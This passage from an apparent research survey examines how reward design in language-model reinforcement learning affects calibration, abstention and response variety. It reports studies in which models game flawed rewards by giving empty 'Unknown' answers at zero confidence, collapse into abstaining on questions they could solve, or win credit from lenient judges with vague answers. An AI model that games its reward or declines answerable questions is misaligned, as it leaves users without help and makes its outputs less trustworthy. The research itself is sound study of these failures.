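Vague answers can still earn credit when precision is measured, because a vague but true sentence counts as necessary and correct if the grader matches it to a criterion. The grader was also weakest at judging necessity, where it agreed only moderately with stronger models.

Simpler fixes leave the coverage reward in place and change the rubric. Developers can add general criteria for necessity and correctness to every prompt, or give more weight to the criteria that penalize faults. *Eat Your Precision* tests both and reports better overall results from the precision term. Fan and Yoon mention another approach, randomly leaving out criteria during training. This should make it harder for a model to rely on the quirks of a few criteria, but an empty answer would still earn credit whenever the judge applied a criterion leniently.

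A better judge only partly solves both problems. In the comparison of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale for medical answers, and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science. The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training with a weak judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising until almost the end of training.

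Cost is the main obstacle to using the best judges throughout training. Sun and colleagues estimated that judging their 1,019 recordings once with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $100. They trained a cheaper judge on nearly 100,000 examples, keeping only verdicts that strong judges agreed on, and added a training stage aimed at false claims of success. Their 35-billion-parameter version accepted 85.0% of the successes and rejected 86.2% of the failures, so it had almost no bias toward leniency or strictness. On the hardest recordings, it still accepted about 40% of the failures. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

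## Rewards for stated confidence and for abstaining

Rubrics and claim checks grade what an answer contains. Developers can also base part of the reward on how confident a model says it is, or on whether it declines to answer. In these experiments, binary rewards mostly left models overconfident. Some graded rewards corrected this, while others taught models to decline questions they could have answered.

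### Overconfidence after binary rewards

In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after the later stages of training. Those stages used a reward model fitted to people's preferences, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of binary rewards.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025, since published in *Nature*), Kalai and colleagues argued that grading for accuracy alone teaches models to guess. They proposed choosing a confidence threshold for answering and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match.

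In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured calibration before and after training the open model Qwen2.5-7B on a binary reward. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed needed paragraphs from two thirds of them. The model's calibration error on these questions fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The rise in accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% explains this drop, since a model that always claims certainty and is right 63% of the time has an error of exactly 0.37. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which is also what constant certainty would produce. The untrained model's average confidence on HotpotQA was at most about 93%, so training removed the little doubt it had.

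Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and a binary reward, and averaged the results over five tests. They measured confidence both as the probability the model gave its response and as the figure it stated when asked. Their overconfidence score covers only the bins where confidence was higher than accuracy. The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

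| Measure | Response probability, before | After | Stated confidence, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Ranking score | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, which by itself shrinks the calibration error of an overconfident model. Whether overconfidence grew depends on how confidence is measured, but the ranking score fell either way, meaning that after binary training the model's confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were right. The ranking score also fell in Damani and colleagues' experiment, from 0.54 to 0.50 on HotpotQA.

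A binary reward ignores stated confidence, so training with it does nothing to keep that confidence accurate. It also allows the model to put all its probability on a single correct response. Ma and colleagues argue that it drives the model to do so, but any mixture of correct responses earns just as much.

Asking for caution in the prompt has little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 then-leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they could abstain and that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. This test can't isolate the cause, because each model had gone through many kinds of training.

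### Correctness minus a penalty for misjudged confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that number and *q*. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, then:

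expected reward = *p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*²

= 2*pq* − *q*²

= *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so stating the true confidence gives the highest average reward. That reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model puts 70% on Canberra and 25% on Sydney as the capital of Australia. Under RLCR, "Canberra, 70%" earns 0.49 on average, "Canberra, 100%" earns 0.40 and "Sydney, 25%" earns about 0.06. A vague reply that the grader marks wrong earns 0 if its stated confidence is 0, and less otherwise. RLCR therefore gives partial credit but still favours a definite answer with an honestly stated confidence, so partial credit need not favour hedging.

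The table compares RLCR with binary training, and with binary training plus a second model that estimates confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
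| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy as binary training.

Much of this gain came from the model no longer claiming to be certain. On HotpotQA, the Brier score was 0.37 after binary training and 0.21 after RLCR. A model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. But the ranking score also improved, so the model did learn something about which answers to doubt. On unfamiliar tests, its stated confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

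Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from the RLCR prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the binary-trained model that prompt, its calibration error was still 0.34, while RLCR's error was 0.09 without the analysis.

### Credit for closeness that favours 0% or 100%

In an appendix to *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) proposes deducting the plain gap between confidence and correctness instead of its square. The aim was to discourage inflated confidence. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected deduction is:

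*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − (2*p* − 1)*q*

This is a straight line in *q*, so the best choice is always at one end. The model should claim certainty if *p* is above 50% and state a confidence of 0 if *p* is below 50%. A model that is 70% sure loses 0.42 on average by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%. This follows from the earlier result that distance-based credit favours the median, because correctness is either 0 or 1 and so is its median.

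Sahoo did not train a model with this reward, but Ma and colleagues trained one with a similar reward. They asked the model to state its confidence after its answer and gave that confidence a separate reward, which affected only the tokens stating it. The reward was the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. They tried three targets: whether the response was correct, the share of responses in its group that were correct, and a mixture of the two.

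| Target for stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| This response's correctness | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| The group's success rate | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| A mixture | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The group's success rate should be the safest target, because a model gets closest to it by stating roughly its honest confidence. Mixing the success rate with the response's own correctness still favours exaggeration. With equal weights and a 70% success rate, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one, so a model that is 70% sure does best by stating 85%.

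In the experiment, however, the group target had the highest calibration error, and the target that should push confidence to the extremes did nearly as well as the mixture. Extreme values do little harm when a model almost always solves some problems and almost always fails others, since 0% and 100% are then close to the truth. The damage from the plain-gap reward's flaw therefore depends on how many questions the model solves only some of the time.

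### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A reward can favor honest confidence on every answer and still favor choosing a bad answer. Suppose the reward is minus the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), with no credit for being right. A model that honestly states confidence *p* then loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average. It loses 0.21 on an answer given with 70% confidence, but nothing on an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence.

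Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. The expected reward must be highest when the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, and an honest model's expected reward must never fall as *p* rises. RLCR meets both conditions, and its expected reward for an honest model is *p*², which always rises with *p*. Doubling the penalty breaks the second condition. The expected reward becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on those questions.

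Replacing the squared gap with a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, also breaks the second condition. A right answer then earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*), so an honest answer has a negative expected reward when confidence is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked needed paragraphs. The table gives its accuracy by difficulty.

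| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus the squared gap only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. The models trained on flawed rewards sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These graded rewards produced safe, empty answers because they gave calibration too much weight relative to correctness.

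The same rewards did not always have this effect. With all the paragraphs present, neither the doubled penalty nor the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy by more than a point, but on a set of hard mathematics problems, both drove it to almost zero. Tan and colleagues left open what determines whether a model discovers the trick. They also found that a logarithmic reward with about a fifth of the weight did no harm.

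Even a sound score can fail if the training software uses it in the wrong way. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained small models to choose from a list of options and scored each sampled choice by how well the model's probability for it matched the outcome. Suppose the model gives the right option 60% and two wrong ones 30% and 10%. The right option scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, while the wrong ones score 0.91 and 0.99 because the model gave them low probabilities. Reinforcement learning then makes the wrong options more likely because they score higher. In one run, accuracy on rating-scale questions fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. The collapse didn't happen when Yuan adjusted the probabilities directly to improve the score. RLCR avoids the problem because its model states confidence separately from choosing an answer.

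### From overconfident to underconfident

Several rewards can have the same optimal stated confidence and still produce different models, because they differ in how much they penalize deviations from it. Tan and colleagues arranged a range of schemes by how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The table shows the expected reward a model loses by stating 90% or 50% confidence when its true chance of being correct is 70%.

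| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-1000" | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| RLCR | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Every reward except the binary one is highest at exactly 70%. Yet models trained on rewards near the top of the table tended to be more overconfident than those trained on rewards near the bottom. This held for three small models, except for one that often broke the required format. On one mathematics dataset, for example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was heavily overconfident after binary training, slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated with RLCR and the hybrid.

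Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar across the sound schemes, with a clear exception for the most cautious one, the hybrid reward. On DeepMath-103K, the set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 33.1% of the easiest group after training with the hybrid reward, compared with 53.1% after binary training. A reward that gives no incentive to answer badly can therefore still lead to lower accuracy.

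### Lost accuracy and repeated confidence values

RLCR has also reduced accuracy in later experiments, mostly on hard problems. The table uses Ma and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B from tests where both models had to state their confidence.

| Test | Binary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
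| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |

The average fell only 0.9 points, from 57.4% to 56.5%. Each AIME year has 30 problems, so the largest drop on AIME is about two problems. Accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7% on a benchmark of hard coding problems and from 94.4% to 93.1% on an easier one.

The reward may explain this pattern. An honest model that raises its chance on a problem from 10% to 20% gains 0.03 in expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under a binary reward. Going from 80% to 90% gains 0.17 under RLCR. So RLCR rewards improvement less on problems the model usually fails.

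Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They prove that updates toward the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right. Their method, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately, reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Removing the separation lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled the calibration error.

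In October 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their 4-billion-parameter RLCR model's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400, then declined while its Brier score kept improving. Someone tracking only the Brier score would have missed the decline.

Their smaller RLCR model stated only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. These may have been about right on average, because the problems were hard for the model, but they do little to separate good answers from bad ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces a similar problem in Qwen3-8B to the starting model, which almost never stated a low confidence. With so few low values to reward, RLCR mostly shifted probability among a few common values, which lowered calibration error without teaching the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

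A model can also improve its score by learning how often it succeeds overall. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used four rewards based on the Brier score to train an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulator. The agent's average stated confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while its true success rate was 0.057. The paper attributes much of the calibration gain to this shift toward the base rate.

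The agent retreated only partly to the base rate, and this brought its overconfident estimates closer to its actual success rate. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after. A control run that rewarded only the correct format showed no such gain.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Abstention is simpler to train than numerical confidence because the model only has to decide whether to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues used a scheme they call Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a wrong answer a penalty of λ. They trained a separate model for each value of λ.

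On MATH, a set of competition problems, they used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels.

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The small penalty was a good trade, since it removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further error removed. That is still worthwhile if an error really does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the cautious model behaved roughly as its reward encouraged. A user who minds errors less would find it far too reluctant to answer.

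The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers to below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained every time. This was a failure of training, because abstaining earned it 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.559 per puzzle even with wrong answers penalized at 20.

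The model with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles, but by step 300 the rate was back to 10%. A developer who stopped training early would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

Some abstentions also depended on chance. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question whenever the model with a penalty of 1 abstained, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model could solve many of the puzzles it had declined, though it may have been right to decline them at first if its reasoning on that attempt hadn't produced a solution.

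*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a sharper switch when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with the same kind of reward. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most problems where its chance of success was too low to justify answering. With a penalty 25% above the critical one, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on only 1% of the others. With four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

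At that level, answering is worthwhile only if the model is right at least 90% of the time, and it was right on only 77–80% of the problems it answered. Declining every problem was therefore better than answering every problem. But answering only the problems it always solved would probably have been better still, so the model abstained too much.

TruthRL, another method with three reward levels, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of this kind can lead to a collapse into abstention. Most of the groups of responses from which the model learns about abstaining contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. In such a group, abstaining always has the highest reward, so the update makes it more likely, even if the model could soon have learned to solve the problem.

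*TIAR* (2026) objects that TruthRL's rewards fix the threshold for answering at 50% for every question. It replaces TruthRL's fixed reward of 0 for abstaining with one that depends on how often the model's attempts succeed, from 1 when they all fail to 0 when half succeed. If the reward changes evenly between those points, the threshold is still 50%, and the change only strengthens the incentive to abstain on hopeless questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as a setting developers can adjust, and reports that it directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

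### Forecasts scored against events

When a model forecasts whether an event will happen, its only answer is a probability. A reward based only on the squared gap between that probability and the outcome is then sound, because the model can't lower its penalty by choosing a worse answer to be certain about. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a model of that size matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

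Developers also have to decide how much to deduct for a missing forecast. The 2025 paper describes a strict version that deducts 1 and a soft version that deducts 0.25, the same penalty that a forecast of 50% always receives. An honest forecast loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is never more than 0.25, so the soft version gives an honest model no reason to withhold a forecast. An overconfident model could still lose fewer points by withholding one. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains agents on questions about upcoming events and scores them once the outcomes are known, deducts 1 for an invalid forecast. It reports that its agents' forecasts improved over consecutive days of training.

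The update rule can make forecasts miscalibrated even when the reward favors calibration. As Yuan recounts, Bereket and Leskovec found in 2025 that GRPO's division by the standard deviation pushes forecasts to the extremes, while subtracting only the group average keeps them calibrated. To see how this can happen, suppose the reward penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and all the forecasts in a group are close to *q*. If the event happens, the slightly higher forecasts do better, by an amount proportional to 1 − *q*. If it doesn't, the lower ones do better, by an amount proportional to *q*. These effects balance on average when *q* equals the event's true probability. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them equally strong, so the forecast keeps rising whenever the event is more likely than not, as it would if the reward used the plain gap.

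Forecasters can also settle on the base rate. The survey warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this under some training set-ups, because a single outcome depends heavily on luck and is weak evidence of which research step was useful. A model that switches from always predicting 50% to always predicting the base rate improves its Brier score without learning anything about any particular event.

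## Loss of variety across the stages of training

The fourth premise also covers variety, which researchers test by comparing many responses to the same prompt before and after training. In the best-documented case, most of the variety disappears before reward-based training begins. Binary rewards and graded scores can then each reduce it further, but the closest available comparison found only a small difference between judge-scored and checked rewards.

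### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The Allen Institute released a copy of Olmo 3 from every stage of training, which allowed Karouzos and colleagues to trace the loss of variety. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. All the versions descend from one pretrained base model. The Think and Instruct lines went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

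The table shows how much each stage reduced or restored embedding distance (the average difference in meaning between responses to the same prompt), as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

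Supervised fine-tuning and preference training caused nearly all the loss of variety in the first two lines, and neither stage scores the model's own responses. The reinforcement learning stage did include partial credit, in the judge's scores for chat responses. Chat made up 20% of the prompts for Think and 29% of those for Instruct, by Ettinger and colleagues' count. Yet Instruct lost only 5 points in this stage, and Think regained 4. Think had little variety left to lose by then, so its small gain doesn't show that the rewards were harmless.

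The fine-tuning data are the most likely cause. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the reasoning examples for Think, so it learned to imitate two similar sources. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models. This second round raised variety from 38% of the base model's to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to draw examples from many models. But the second dataset also differed in content, and retraining a model that has lost variety may restore some of it whatever the data. A clean test would change only the number of source models.

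Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers had lost variety because it reasons before answering. When they made it answer directly, accuracy fell by as much as 32 percentage points, and they concluded that variety didn't recover. Their figures show an exception for summaries. On one set of forum posts, the distance between summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, but the summaries also became much worse.

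OLMo 2, an older model from the same institute, shows a similar decline. Khoriaty and colleagues applied their surprise-based measure to ten responses per prompt from each of four stages of its training. Variety fell at every stage, including the last, which used checked rewards. Variety can therefore fall during reinforcement learning even without a judge that gives partial credit.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer kinds of right answer

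Some of the lost variety is just mistakes the model no longer makes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct responses on six tasks with checkable answers.

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct responses |
|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
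| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The figures for code may be too low because an embedding model built for ordinary text can miss differences between programs. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead, the average distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think.

The clearest narrowing during reinforcement learning happened in Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, but the distance between correct responses fell from 0.137 to 0.074. Removing mistakes can't explain that drop, because the measure includes only correct responses. The rewards for mathematics were binary, so partial credit didn't cause it directly, although the chat scores in the same run might have contributed.

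Less varied answers make repeated sampling less useful. If a model reaches its answers in different ways, its errors partly cancel out, and the most common of 16 answers is more reliable than a single one. On GSM8K, this majority voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. RL-Zero-Math and a version of Think that skipped its reasoning both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. RL-Zero-Math's correct responses were about twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the other model.

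On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, voting lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% on one attempt to 6.9%. It also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so pretraining alone can make a wrong answer the most common one.

### Judge scores and checked rewards

The RL-Zero versions come closest to the comparison required for the fourth premise, because they share a starting model and skip the stages that cause most of the loss of variety. The table gives each version's average embedding distance over the 15 tasks, relative to the base model's, and the distance between its correct responses on GSM8K.

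| Version | Reward | Variety kept | Distance between correct GSM8K responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 100% | 0.135 |
| RL-Zero-IF | Instructions followed, checked by a program | 99% | 0.137 |
| RL-Zero-Math | Correct answer, checked by a program | 95% | 0.124 |
| RL-Zero-Code | Tests passed | 88% | 0.127 |
| RL-Zero-General | Includes a judge's score | 87% | 0.110 |

RL-Zero-General lost the most variety, but only one point more than RL-Zero-Code. Its correct responses were also the least varied of the four on two harder mathematics tests and on IFEval. One would expect this if judge scores narrowed answers more than checks do.

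The result deserves little weight for three reasons. Ettinger and colleagues use the phrase "general run" for training on a mixture of mathematics, code, instructions and chat, so RL-Zero-General may have had binary rewards as well as judge scores. The prompts also differed between versions. Finally, runs with similar rewards can differ by more than the gap between the code and general versions. On the eight tasks outside mathematics, code and TruthfulQA, RL-Zero-Code kept 85% of the base model's variety and RL-Zero-General kept 83%, but a second code version, trained for longer, kept 94%.

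The choice of tasks can also reverse the ranking. On the three code tasks, RL-Zero-General kept 100% of the variety and RL-Zero-Code kept 90%. Karouzos and colleagues inferred from this that pass-or-fail rewards for code narrow a model's answers more than general rewards do.

The 93% average for all six RL-Zero versions may understate how much reinforcement learning reduces variety, because in these tests the training often changed little. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, and the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%. The second code version changed much more on HumanEval, where its accuracy rose from 18% to 66%. The embedding distance between its correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071, although their structure remained about as varied as before. A binary or test-based reward may therefore reduce variety more where the model learns more from it.

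### How a binary reward narrows the right answers

A binary reward gives all right answers to a question the same advantage, but training can still favour the one the model already gives most often, because under the rule for simple policies described earlier, that answer's logit grows fastest.

Suppose a policy gives one right answer 40% of the time, another right answer 10% and a wrong answer the other 50%. The table shows the effect of applying the rule over many small updates.

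| Right answers in total | Commoner right answer | Rarer right answer | Odds between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| 90% | 81.6% | 8.4% | About 10 to 1 |
| 99% | 95.8% | 3.2% | About 30 to 1 |

The rarer answer loses two thirds of its probability even though both answers earn full marks, so this is a different process from the attraction to middling answers.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) cites several papers that attribute a common pattern in training on checked rewards to such self-reinforcing updates. The model gets better at solving problems in one attempt but worse at solving them at least once in many attempts. The paper adds that most updates in ordinary training come too late to help the model solve new problems and mainly concentrate probability on answers it already gives.

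Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the loss of variety also spreads between problems. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, a binary reward and a KL penalty. They compared all the answers sampled during training with the same number of answers from the untrained model. The model in training solved problems faster at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more of them.

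Song and colleagues found that, on problems the model never solved during training, it gave fewer different answers than the untrained model did. Unsolved problems produce no updates, so the loss of variety had apparently spread from the problems the model did solve. This made it less likely to stumble on the solutions it lacked.

Binary rewards don't always have this effect. In Ettinger and colleagues' RL-Zero run on mathematics, the share of competition problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose along with single-attempt accuracy. Song and colleagues note that the decline typically appears with much larger numbers of attempts, such as 512, so the two findings are compatible.

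### How graded scores can add to the loss

With a KL penalty, a binary reward has a limit that graded scores lack. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

reference probability × exp(reward/β)

The odds between two answers therefore equal their odds in the reference model multiplied by *e* raised to the power of the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers at odds of 9 to 1, and β is 0.05.

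| Reward | Odds of the commoner answer to the rarer one |
|---|---|
| Binary, both answers right | 9 to 1 |
| Judge scores the commoner answer 0.05 higher | About 24 to 1 |
| Judge scores the commoner answer 0.2 higher | About 491 to 1 |
| Judge scores the rarer answer 0.2 higher | About 1 to 6 |

The binary reward does not change the odds between two equally good answers because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so any loss of variety between them comes from the training process. A graded score changes the policy that training aims for. If the judge scored one of the two answers 0.2 higher, even a perfect training method would almost eliminate the other. With the KL penalty weight of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, that gap would produce odds of about 1,336 to 1. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

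The last row shows that graded scores needn't favour the most common answer. If the judge prefers the rarer answer, that one becomes the most common, and the answers end up slightly more evenly distributed than before. Graded scores make common answers more common only if judges tend to prefer them.

Partial-credit rewards also allow training to continue after every response is right. Suppose a judge gives four equally good responses 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92. A binary reward would give all four a 1 and produce no update. With the judge's scores, the last response has an advantage of +0.015 and the others −0.005. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these become about +1.73 and −0.58, so a difference of 0.02 produces as strong an update as a real difference in quality might. Ettinger and colleagues left out this division, which may be one reason their judge-scored prompts did little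 harm.

### Raters and judges that prefer familiar text

The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* argues that people who compare responses tend to choose familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. A reward model fitted to their choices would give familiar responses higher scores.

Suppose the reward includes a bonus for familiarity equal to α times the logarithm of a response's probability in the reference model. In the formula above for the best policy, this bonus raises the reference odds to the power of 1 + α/β. If α equals β, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and if α is twice β, they become 729 to 1. Even a small familiarity bonus can therefore have a large effect if the KL penalty is also weak.

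Human taste can't directly explain the loss of variety in Olmo 3's preference training, because the developers mostly chose the preferred response by which model had written it. For Instruct, GPT models also judged some of the pairs. Instruct lost 23 points of variety at this stage, compared with 4 for Think, whose pairs had no such judgments. The difference is consistent with a biased judge, but Instruct also began the stage with more variety to lose. Karouzos and colleagues favour the second explanation.

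### Reward models that rank equal answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, studied reward models that give different scores to equally good responses, a fault they call oversensitivity. They measured discriminative ability and specificity separately. Discriminative ability is the chance that a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Specificity is the chance that it gives two equally good responses the same score, within a small tolerance. Standard benchmarks mostly test discriminative ability.

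One of their examples is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Six of the eight answers in the table below are right, including winners of the doubles, and a fair grader would score those six equally. The scores come from two popular reward models, whose scales aren't comparable.

| Answer | Right? | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic (men's singles) | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
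| Simona Halep (women's singles) | Yes | – | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová (women's doubles) | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei (women's doubles) | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Robert Farah (men's doubles) | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal (men's doubles) | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

ArmoRM scored both singles champions above all four doubles champions, as one would expect from a preference for famous names. Skywork scored Djokovic 18 points above Farah, although both answers were correct, and scored Farah below Sock, an incorrect answer. If a developer trained on Skywork's raw scores with a β of 1, the best policy would multiply the odds of Djokovic over Farah by about 66 million. Developers often rescale such scores, but rescaling would still leave some equally correct answers ranked above others.

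On this question, Skywork's discriminative ability was 83% and its specificity only 25%. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be oversensitive. Suppose responses fall into distinct levels of quality, and the model adds to each score a small error that varies from response to response but never exceeds half the distance between levels. The model will never rank a worse response above a better one, but it will almost never give two equally good responses the same score.

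Treating small gaps as ties has limited benefit. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that, when the quirks are spread evenly over that range, the average of discriminative ability and specificity can't exceed five sixths, whatever the tolerance. Making an overly fine score coarser by grouping its values into the right levels raises that average to 1. If there are only two levels, the score becomes a binary reward.

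The method finds the groups without knowing the levels in advance. It runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and measures how much each score varies. It then groups responses whose scores don't reliably differ. On a benchmark of questions with several equally good answers, this reduced oversensitivity but modestly weakened the reward model's ability to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

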